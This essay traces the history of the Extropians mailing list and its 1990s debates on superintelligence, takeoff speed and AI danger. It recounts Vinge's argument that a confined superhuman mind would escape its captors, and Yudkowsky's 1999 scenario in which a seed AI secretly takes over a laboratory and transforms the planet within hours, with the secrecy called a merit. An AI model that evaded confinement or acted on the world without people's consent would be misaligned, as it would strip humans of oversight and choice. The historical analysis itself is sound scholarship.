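# The Extropians, SL4 and the Singularity Summits: how AI optimists and AI worriers began together and came apart

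## Who were the Extropians, and what beliefs did they share?

The Extropians were a loose movement of programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians, mostly American. They came together at the end of the 1980s around a magazine, and later around a small nonprofit, a series of conferences and a busy e-mail list. They hoped to use technology, including artificial intelligence, to end ageing, raise human intelligence and leave the planet. The subscribers of the 1990s included several people who later argued that a machine much cleverer than its makers could destroy them, and several who never accepted that argument.

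Their general creed was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other human limits. Max More, the English philosopher who wrote most of the movement's doctrine, presented it in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) as an extension of humanism that kept its trust in reason and progress but did not treat death or the present human mind as fixed. He called Extropianism one "brand" of transhumanism. The word Extropian came to mean either a follower of this optimistic, mostly libertarian brand or a subscriber to its mailing list, and the two groups did not fully overlap.

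A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The argument that one might arrive suddenly goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

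Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he first gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through AI, computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biology.

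The word "Singularity" already had several meanings. The Extropians' list of frequently asked questions, which survives in part as Krieger, Forste and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, defines it as the time when technical progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. The same answer attributes another meaning to Vinge, a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Vinge's 1993 paper is stricter than either because it requires superhuman intelligence, without which, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches.

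### A magazine, an institute and a list

More founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. The title was coined as the opposite of entropy, and More used it for the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The term was always a metaphor, not a physical quantity. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* wrongly credited More with the word. More (2013) said in *DNA India* that his co-editor coined it, and a footnote in *Next Steps*, Extropy Institute's farewell letter, also names Bell.

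The magazine had run to 17 issues by 1996, according to Reboil's personal wiki entry *Extropy*. Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists the contents of a 1993 issue, which included "Pigs in cyberspace" by the roboticist Hans Moravec, pieces on electronic cash and nanocomputers, and an essay by More on technological self-transformation. A later cover showed a mock banknote from the year 2030, denominated in "hayeks" after the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek.

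More and Bell set up the Extropy Institute in 1990. Decades later, in a comment on Roots of Progress, More recalled that they were "two graduate students" with no money, and that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. The Observer (1995) reported that some of the movement's followers were crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California, and described More as a pony-tailed 30-year-old from Bristol.

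The mailing list came next, in 1991 according to More (1997) in *Extropy Institute information*. Two years later he wrote "1991 or 1992", but in August 1996 he had said the list was five years old, which supports the earlier date. Its first organiser was Perry Metzger, a libertarian security specialist who, according to More (1996) in *Re: History/archive of list*, soon turned it over to others.

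The Institute probably held its first conference in 1994. Its own conference page gives that year, as does More's reference to a paper presented at EXTRO 1, although Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates it to 1992. The second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995, had the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as keynote speaker. The fifth met in San Jose in June 2001.

On 3 May 2006 the Institute's president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), told the list in *ANNOUNCE* that the Institute was closing. Her letter reported that the board had unanimously deemed its mission "essentially completed". More thought the precautionary principle disastrous, and the remaining task was to promote his alternative, the Proactionary Principle. The list still runs under the name ExI-Chat.

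### What More's Principles committed people to

The Principles went through several versions. The 1995 text listed five, abbreviated to the slogan "Best do it so!": Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Spontaneous Order meant, above all, the free market. More wrote that humanity was evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy, towards a system in which autonomous agents shared power. By 1998 he had replaced Spontaneous Order with the milder Open Society, though Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* stayed on the reading list. Open Society opposed coercion and central control but allowed that many kinds of social order might serve Extropian ends.

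The optimism did not soften much. In 1995 More attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism" for its stream of doomsday predictions. In 1998 he told readers to dismiss gloom and defeatism, to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate, and to surge ahead. He did favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he refused to stifle progress. The 1998 Principles do not discuss machines whose aims might differ from their makers'. More expected people to evolve together with their machines and finally merge with them, so the question hardly arose.

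The Principles were not very binding, and a subscriber could share the Extropians' hopes and argue about everything else. Max More insisted that the Principles were not a set of rules and did not specify particular technologies or conclusions. The FAQ joked that the most important Extropian quality was a dogmatic opposition to dogmatism.

### Who was really there

Popular accounts may overstate how many famous people took part in the extropians mailing list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable copy of the archive, repeats Wikipedia's list of members, which includes Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Minsky gave a keynote and Drexler's books were on More's reading list, but neither fact shows that either man wrote to the mailing list. Giulio Prisco,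 a long-time subscriber, recalls in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that Assange mostly lurked.

For some of the people who matter later, the messages themselves settle it. A selection of posts from September 1998 by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) has four familiar names in a single debate about the Singularity:

- Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP and later received the first Bitcoin transaction.
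- Robin Hanson, an economist who became one of the most persistent critics of the intelligence explosion.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, not yet twenty, who would help found the Singularity Institute in 2000.
- Vinge himself.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was on the Extropians' mailing list by 1999. That September Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the list who had founded the Extropy Institute and similar bodies, who had paid for them and what their charters said. He added that he was sure readers could guess why he wanted to know. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?*, answered that the Swedish transhumanist association had begun as a mailing list. The Singularity Institute followed ten months later, so the Extropians supplied at least one model for it as well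 as an audience. Vita-More, a designer and writer on human enhancement, ran the Extropy Institute and posted its obituary.

The evidence for three others is less direct. In the 1998 Principles, More thanks ten people for comments on drafts, including "Nicholas Bostrom", the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*. In his later comment, More names Bostrom as a participant. Nick Szabo, who devised self-executing "smart contracts", wrote four articles for the magazine and spoke at the 2001 conference. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed an early digital currency called b-money and now hosts an index of the old messages. Prisco remembers both Szabo and Dai as experts in the list's technical discussions of cryptography. There is no good reason to doubt him, though he was writing in 2014, as an admirer.

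### Five premises

Five premises recur in the texts of the time, although no Extropian document sets out a shared theory of superintelligence. Optimists and worriers mostly took these premises for granted in their later arguments.

1. Minds are computation. The FAQ's authors held that memory, identity and desire lie in the connections between neurons, so that a sufficiently exact computer model of a brain should have the same personality as the original. They called the transfer "uploading". Agreement was wide but not complete. In *Extropians Digest* (1993), Finney and others argue with Tim Starr, who sided with the philosopher John Searle in denying that running a program is enough for understanding. Finney said that Starr was the only person he had ever encountered who actually supported Searle's argument. Steve Witham, on Finney's side, was more modest than most: he claimed only that Searle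 had failed to *disprove* the computational view.

2. Machines can exceed human minds. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, there was little doubt that they could build a better one shortly afterwards. The FAQ has a sum to go with this. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that fire up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second. A 64-bit chip running at 300 MHz handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰, and a hundred PCs, which cost as much as hiring one engineer, about 2 × 10¹². That left computers short by a factor of some 50,000 in 1998. If performance for the price doubled every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years, or around 2030; the FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity. The weakness is plain enough. The sum counts raw speed and says nothing about who writes the software, which Vinge expected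 to take many false starts.

3. The change may be fast. Vinge spoke of a runaway that might throw away the old human rules "in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. The FAQ's account, with progress speeding up over centuries and then levelling off, is much gentler. "May" is as far as the agreement went.

4. The stakes are very large. More wanted an indefinite lifespan and expansion into the universe without end. Vinge thought immortality achievable if things went as well as anyone could hope, but he also named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and then suggested that it might not be the scariest.

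5. A few determined people can affect the outcome. "We are the initiators," Vinge wrote, and even the largest avalanche starts with small things. He believed that competition made the Singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, but that people could still choose the initial conditions. He admitted that he did not know what the right nudge was. More, for his part, told Extropians to take charge and create the future they wanted.

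The fifth premise left room for a disagreement, important later, about the role of a determined minority. Vinge's initiators set the starting conditions for everybody, and they may get only one try. More distrusted any group of experts who proposed to steer a whole society, and he wanted many experiments running at once, each with the consent of those involved. Many subscribers took both men seriously, although their views were rather different.

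### What survives of the list

According to the same post about the browsable copy, the public archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, an average of about 45 a day. Subjects ranged from Mars and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) to morality and politics, and AI was one of many. Including the successor list, the total is 256,000 messages over 20 years. Traffic was uneven. The statistics Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* show a quiet week with 24 messages from 21 people.

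The early years are hard to document. The original list was private, and subscribers needed an author's permission to pass a message on. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, wrote on 3 August that the first five years had no archive and that a public one had started only a couple of weeks earlier. He had almost all the old posts, mostly on floppy disks. Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed that a volunteer gather everyone's private copies and run a program to delete the words of anyone who had not consented. More seconded the idea, but it did not lead to a complete public archive of those years. Finney was still lamenting the loss ten years later.

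When Yudkowsky heard in June 1999 that nobody had kept those posts, he wrote a message, mostly in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied in *Re: Nextropians*, "Eliezer, relax!" He said he had practically all of the posts and believed at least two other people did too.

So a claim about what "the Extropians" thought before mid-1996 rests on the magazine, the Principles, Vinge's paper, later memories and a few digests that somebody put online despite the old rule. One of these digests contains the quarrel over Searle and a July 1993 thread with the subject line "AI's as dangerous slaves".

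## What did the Extropians say about superintelligence in the 1990s?

The July 1993 thread shows that subscribers were discussing dangerous AI early on. Their best-preserved debate about superintelligence came five years later, when Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's Singularity. He first collected comments from about a dozen people, including More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. The discussion continued in September 1998 on the Extropians' list, where Hanson passed on Vinge's replies.

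In the fifteen selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson explains why he asked the mailing list to discuss only the opinions of Vernor Vinge, the man most associated with the word "singularity". Many people expected some large and rapid change, but few agreed on what it was or why it would happen, and discussions turned into lists of possibilities before anyone had examined one properly.

### Could anyone see past the Singularity?

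Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that technology would plausibly produce superhuman intelligence before long, and that progress after that would be qualitatively harder to understand than any earlier advance. The rest was speculation, which he enjoyed but admitted he had no business doing. He distinguished three cases: no Singularity; a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within hours to months; and a soft takeoff, in which this takes years to decades.

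He also said how he would bet, though he called betting foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems. Although he had made the idea of the Singularity famous, he ranked second the possibility that it would never happen, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Two gentler routes tied for third: the amplification of human intelligence, and "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into one global organism.

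Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, preferred the word "horizon". He argued that people grow cleverer as they approach it, so they see further and never reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might experience it that way. But he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he doubted that the person would still be the same afterward. "Horizon" seemed to him the wrong word for the change from embryo to child, even though the child contains everything the embryo was.

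Hal Finney criticized the popular claim that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. If insects understand nothing, the comparison seems to rule out any human understanding of posthumans. Finney replied that evolution has given insects a working model of the world, which handles people fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which would catch them. Lice, fleas and roaches have thrived around humans without knowing what humans are thinking. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans and miss nearly everything else. This is a good argument against total ignorance, but it does not show that people could predict what they most need to know.

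In his contribution to Hanson's collection, Bostrom argued that people could know a good deal about the world after the Singularity, because the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, which would then shape the world. If nobody could know anything about that world, he pointed out, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. In his view, only a serious mistake would give a superintelligence a goal its makers didn't intend. Later worriers used similar examples, but came to think such a mistake would be very easy to make.

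### How fast would change come?

Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, even though human brains had not become any faster. Since then, computers had become vastly faster, but growth had hardly changed.

Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to matter. Within a few decades they could make up nearly all of it, and if their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, the capacity to solve problems might grow a millionfold. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and worked out that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. That is growth of about 41% a year, far above normal, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

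The most coherent case for an explosion that Hanson had seen was one by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because human researchers keep improving the machines. Once computers match people and do the research themselves, the first doubling still takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on:

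2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed is infinite, at least on paper.

Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the thinking power of all humanity, it should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it depended on the number of people in hardware research, half a century of hiring should have shortened it too. He also did not believe that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. The reason he had given in his earlier comment was that people make the easy improvements first. Engineers had become much "smarter" with the help of computers, but their design problems had also become harder.

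Yudkowsky replied that the calculation was only an illustration and did not describe a plausible future. He called it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He defended the argument that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened, so past human progress is no longer a guide. He had told Finney a few days earlier why he expected this from AI in particular. Enhancing human brains is a slow cycle with two stages, in which people improve a technology and the technology improves people, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage.

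Damien Sullivan had the best answer to this. Engineers already used one generation of chips to design the next, he argued, so the loop Yudkowsky described had been running for years and had produced steady exponential growth. He asked why the next step should be explosive. Yudkowsky's case for a sharp break ultimately rested on his opinion of his own abilities. He thought that with computing power equal to one brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

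Sullivan also suggested that the Singularity might have happened already. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that firms, held together by language, money and law, routinely do what no human mind could. He thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives but leave the process above the human level much the same. In Hanson's collection, More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself but still expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that human-level minds had existed for a long time without building cleverer ones, and that even a superintelligence would need money, allies and time for its experiments.

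Hanson gave up on his focused discussion on 16 September. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. The complaint was fair, because Vinge's betting list had come with almost no argument. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody of the Bible in which each man, including Hanson and Yudkowsky himself, sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Mitchell Porter then announced that he had settled the remaining questions by flipping a coin. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the speed of the takeoff.

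### Vinge's warning of 1993

None of the fifteen posts argues that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Vinge had been much gloomier in 1993. He thought that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, whereas Good had imagined an obedient machine that would be humanity's last invention.

Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge thought this impractical, and asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners in their own homes, with captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within several such years. He called this kind of mind, which is human in quality but runs faster, "weak superhumanity". He also expected a stronger kind,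 better in the way that a human mind is better than a dog's, however fast the dog thinks. The prisoner in his thought experiment has a human wish to escape, but Vinge did not explain why a machine would have one.

He was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine. He thought rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous one.

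Vinge thought a world that still used minds of roughly human ability as components might be scarier than extinction. Some of these minds might only process signals, while others might be quite humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove a clearly safer route to superintelligence, but concluded only that it might give people more options. Humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, he argued, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

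None of this led Vinge to propose a halt, since he expected competition to defeat any ban.

### Who wanted to slow AI down?

Some subscribers went further. In February 1998, in *Singularity or Holocaust?*, Hughes (1998) passed on a warning from a subscriber who signed himself den Otter that unless transhumanists organised, almost none of them would survive the Singularity, because "the powers that be" would crush them. The threat was other people at least as much as machines. Another member answered that rich posthumans would profit from trade with everyone else. Hughes replied that nanotechnology would make the posthumans self-sufficient and leave them no economic reason to keep the rest around.

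Eugen Leitl, one of the list's most persistent pessimists, told Hughes that making the Singularity benign "may well be a dream", and he did not think the Extropians could make a major difference (Leitl, 1998). The next day he described the bad case, which he called a Blight after the malign intelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. One or more "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences, would emerge suddenly from the web or from an artificial life experiment. They would be hostile or indifferent, and people would have no chance. He allowed that the Singularity might also be slow and benign. Sandberg (1998) rejected Leitl's further claim that biological creatures could not survive even halfway through a Darwinian Singularity.

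That December, Billy Brown asked Yudkowsky why anyone should build a seed AI, an AI that starts below human level but can redesign itself. Brown (1998) called building one extremely dangerous. He and Yudkowsky agreed that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on such a system. Brown argued that a fixed set of moral rules would eventually break and a flexible set would mutate. He thought the best anyone could do was teach the machine to work out its own rules and hope that they required it to be nice.

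Brown preferred to start with weaker AI that was not sentient and to let many people have copies. Brown thought this might delay sentient AI by a decade or so, although somebody would eventually make a sentient version by accident. By then it might be possible to join parts of the AI to a human mind, and humanity's fate would not depend on one individual.

Bostrom disagreed with both men about values, and the three were divided over whether a superintelligence would be good of its own accord and whether its makers could build goodness in. Yudkowsky had suggested that superintelligences would follow morality if it was objective. In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted, Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent humans are very wicked. The next day Bostrom (1998) wrote that a superintelligence could work out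 what people meant by their moral terms, but that its builders should give it a particular set of values.

Den Otter made the strongest case for delay, on openly selfish grounds. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) wrote that a rational person would put off the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until he could himself transcend. He reasoned from Vinge's limit on prediction that if no human can predict a Power, any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat. In July he called the plan to build a seed AI and hope for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted to hold AI back for about twenty years, until a group of people could upload their minds and all transcend at the same moment.

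The replies came from several directions:

- Yudkowsky (1999) answered that if only one person could win, everybody would sabotage everybody else, and each would start with a chance of one in six billion. If Powers made from AI were hostile, Powers made from humans almost certainly would be too. Yudkowsky later remarked that "reckless" and "suicidal" were almost exactly the words he had used about trying to stop the Singularity.
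- Lorrey objected that somebody had to be first, and proposed to screen candidates with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter thought that this would catch only the bad liars, and that even the kindest person might become genocidal after the change.
- More did not want total control for anyone, himself included. Even ultraintelligent beings, he wrote in a passage that Yudkowsky preserved, should benefit from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter could not see why a mind able to expand at will would need peers.

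Leitl's objection was more technical. He expected people to evolve AI in fast simulations rather than code it by hand, and he thought the starting conditions would not affect the final result. If he was right, Bostrom's advice to choose the machine's values was useless. In *RE: Singularity?*, Leitl (1999) thought such an AI might arrive well before uploading. He called it "a very dangerous thing to build indeed" because it would be nonhuman and able to reinforce its own growth. He added that perhaps the world needed another Kaczynski, the American who had killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against technology. When another member asked what he meant, Leitl said, with a winking face, that he was playing devil's advocate.

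That joke is poor evidence of a policy. Leitl's plainest call for restraint came later, in June 2002, when he wrote that people should reduce the rate of experiments with self-enhancing systems and make themselves less vulnerable in the meantime. Ames (2002) called reducing the rate of experiments totally impractical, given the millions of computers around the world. Den Otter did not expect a ban to work either, and suggested in March 2000 that worried individuals approach the leading AI scientists and their funders and explain what the research might lead to.

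### Why nanotechnology was the nearer fear

Many of these arguments took place amid fears about molecular nanotechnology. As Drexler had described it, this technology would build things atom by atom, and its devices might build copies of themselves. One fear was "grey goo", in which such copies multiply out of control and consume everything around them. The other, perhaps more serious, was that people would deliberately use nanotechnology in war.

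Part of the reason was the expected order of events. In March 1999 Yudkowsky thought that a nanotechnological war would realistically come before 2015, a seed AI around 2020, and the first superintelligence made from a human not until about 2040. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. Destruction also seemed much easier than transcendence, since one person might wreck the world with far cruder tools than uploading required. Yudkowsky (1998) had also told Brown that he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, because that would only help someone like Saddam Hussein get it.

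The last reason was that a superintelligence might be kind, unlike goo. This made AI look like a possible rescue, and Yudkowsky wanted to build it before the nanotechnologists finished their work. Den Otter thought AI was the greater danger. He saw nanotechnology as fairly stupid technology in the hands of fairly stupid people. He thought they might escape it by moving into space, but that nobody could escape a superhuman AI.

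All these dates were guesses. Hanson complained in 1998 that Drexler had written at length about nanotechnology but had never, to Hanson's knowledge, publicly defended his private opinions about how soon it would arrive. The argument for haste depended heavily on which of the two inventions came first, and people had little basis for predicting that.

### How typical were these people?

Eight people, a tiny share of the list's contributors, wrote the fifteen posts, and Hanson wrote four of them. He had asked whether Vinge was right about speed and prediction, not whether anyone should welcome the result, so the lack of fear in these posts is weak evidence of how afraid the members were. The warnings have the opposite bias because they come from a search for warnings. Den Otter and Leitl also posted often, which can make two people look like a faction. The messages show that hope, doubt and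 fear were all on the list by 1998, sometimes in the same person, but not how many silent readers agreed with any of them.

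## Why did Yudkowsky first want superintelligence as soon as possible?

Yudkowsky was one of the subscribers who felt both hope and fear. Between 1996 and 2000 he wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible, and by 2000 his main reason for hurrying was that he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone first. In his surviving writing, the hope appears before the fear.

### The arithmetic of "Staring into the Singularity"

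Yudkowsky wrote the first version of this essay on 18 November 1996, when he was 17, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a revision from more than four years later, so some of its wording may be newer than the idea. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already published a similar argument in 1985.

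A blogger copied out the opening in 2005, in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*. Yudkowsky began with the familiar observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He then reworded it to say that speed doubles every two years of work, and again to say that it doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researcher experiences them. The three statements are equivalent for human researchers, but not for a researcher who runs on a computer, because a mind that runs twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

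Once machines match people and take over the research, this gives the series that Hanson attacked in 1998:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 48 months

Each term is half the one before, so the total never passes twice the first term. After 42 months the machines are only eight times as fast as at the start, and all the other doublings happen in the remaining six months. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

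The calculation depends on the assumption that every input to research speeds up along with the computers. Thinking might, but a new chip also needs experiments, a factory and deliveries of material. If some fixed share of the original 24 months goes on things like these, the series behaves quite differently:

| Share of the work that does not speed up | First five doublings, in months | What happens in the long run |
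|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite speed after 48 months |
| A tenth | 24, 13.2, 7.8, 5.1, 3.75 | A doubling about every 2.4 months |
| Half | 24, 18, 15, 13.5, 12.75 | A doubling about every 12 months |

If even a tenth of the work stays at the old pace, the sum has no limit and the speed never becomes infinite. Growth is very fast, but only exponential. If half the work stays at the old pace, growth ends up about twice as fast as before, far short of a Singularity.

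The problems may also get harder, as Hanson argued. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, the extra work exactly offsets the researchers' extra speed, and every doubling still takes 24 months.

Physics rules out infinite speed. Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a given volume and amount of energy can hold only a limited amount of information. If a civilisation spread into space at the speed of light, its computing power would grow roughly with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. But Yudkowsky's argument did not need infinite speed. Ten doublings would make the machines about a thousand times faster, and all ten would fit inside the 48 months if thought really were the only bottleneck. This calculation makes a fast takeoff conceivable, but it is not a reason to want one.

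### A list for people in a hurry

On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians in *LIST* that he had set up a separate mailing list for Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". The list was to open on 11 April. The charter gives the date as Sunday, 11 March, and Timelines also says March, but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday.

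Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the parent of the new list, and he was rather fond of it. He wrote that at its best it was a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also listed three complaints he had heard repeatedly: that there was too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody taking part had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

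The new list was his answer to all three. He would approve every subscription himself, and he wanted Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers as well as enthusiasts. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he expected to relax the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Most posts would be announcements. A member who published an opinion could reply to a response once, and anyone who wanted to argue further would have to write a new article or go back to the Extropians.

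Yudkowsky also banned some subjects, including philosophy, ethics and whether a future was desirable in principle, though members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. The rule made sense for a working group tired of long debates. It also meant that the people most committed to building a superintelligence were not supposed to discuss at length on the forum whether it would be a good thing.

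### A quiet morning in 2008

On 18 October 1999, Yudkowsky posted his "hoped-for timeline" for the next hundred months in *>H* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He wrote it with some humour but also meant it as advice on how to proceed.

Little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist at the time of writing, asks to use Planetary Computing Day. On the eighth of each month, people around the world donate their computers' spare capacity to a charity. The organisers all happen to be Singularitarians. A press release full of technobabble mentions the test of an AI but leaves out the word "Singularity". A hostile foundation protests, as usual, and journalists are bored by the story.

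In Yudkowsky's scenario, the seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time, it gets past an old bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself, unseen by anyone outside one room. By 10 it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, where it makes an assembler, one of Drexler's self-copying devices. By 11 the assemblers are spreading through the atmosphere. There is "No time to panic" before the Singularity arrives at 2 p.m.

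In this scenario, the whole planet changes in five hours and almost nobody is asked first. Yudkowsky considered the secrecy a merit, because people who had no warning couldn't riot or interfere. He didn't explain in this message why superintelligence was urgent enough to justify this secrecy.

### Why AI had to come first

He explained it on the first day of 2000. In a message headed "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, gave the Extropians a link to a document of 403 kilobytes and a target date of 2010. The surviving copy of Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, is a revision of April 2001, with notes added after the Institute's founding, but the main argument is still there. It goes roughly like this:

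1. The present state of the world cannot last. It ends when people destroy themselves or when they invent better minds.
2. Nanotechnology is the likeliest cause of extinction, mainly through war and less through an accident with grey goo. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that explained why the Cold War never became a nuclear one, and that nanoweapons lacked them. He expected powerful organisations to race for the weapons and then use them for blackmail or attack.
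3. Holding the technology back would not help. He believed that attempts to suppress a technology only do more damage, and that in any large group at least one person will do the thing everybody fears.
4. A mind above the human level, with enough power, could prevent the catastrophe. In his picture the AI would fill the world with "tiny guardians" able to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.
5. Only AI could arrive in time. At the current rate of progress he expected nanotechnology around 2010 and, as before, AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040. AI was ten years behind, but it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading was much too far behind.
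6. Somebody therefore had to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Yudkowsky admitted that some of these steps were weak. He found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what each would make possible. He also admitted that he was leaving out the source of his dates. So the second step, which supplies the urgency, was the one he could describe least well. No nanotechnological war had broken out by 2010, and none has since.

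Yudkowsky's target was odd even by his own estimates. He put the chance of nanotechnology arriving by 2010 at about one half, possibly higher, so a project that finished on time would have had a roughly even chance of finishing after nanotechnology arrived. He therefore preferred 2005, though elsewhere in the same document he worried that 2005 might be the real deadline.

The argument also takes for granted that the AI would use its power well, an assumption that Yudkowsky later abandoned.

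He had a general method for choices like this, which he called navigation. For each action, multiply the probability of every possible future by its value, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and another lowers these to 20% and 45%. Suppose a Singularity is worth *S*, a nanowar costs *N* and everything else counts as zero. Then the second action is better when

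0.45*S* − 0.20*N* > 0.50*S* − 0.30*N*, or *N* > *S*/2

Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was not to lose permanently. By that rule, someone who fears extinction at least half as much as he wants the Singularity should accept a somewhat lower chance of the Singularity to avoid the war. The rule also led Yudkowsky to reject quarrels among Singularitarians. If supporters of uploading sabotaged AI, both groups would progress more slowly and the war would become more likely.

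### Ten years of programming

The Plan's first practical steps were much more modest. Yudkowsky did not believe any single team could write a whole mind, so he wanted to create an industry that would do most of the work for its own reasons. A new programming language called Flare would come first, followed by Aicore, free software that would help ordinary programmers find bugs and save their employers money. Volunteers and companies would improve both. Later versions would understand their own code, and a final project, Elisson, would turn the best of them into a seed AI.

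At the time, Yudkowsky had about half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he called his schedule a set of wild guesses. He did not expect Aicore to have many users for at least four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic" and left six years for everything else.

Yudkowsky also planned for failure. If nanotechnology came first, he thought some people should be living in self-sufficient space stations before the war began, and he put the survival of the species before that of any individual, himself included. He suggested storing the knowledge of AI in Australia, where people might survive a nuclear war and try again. Den Otter was also afraid, but he had wanted to delay the Singularity until he personally could be part of it.

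### Funders, the public and the law

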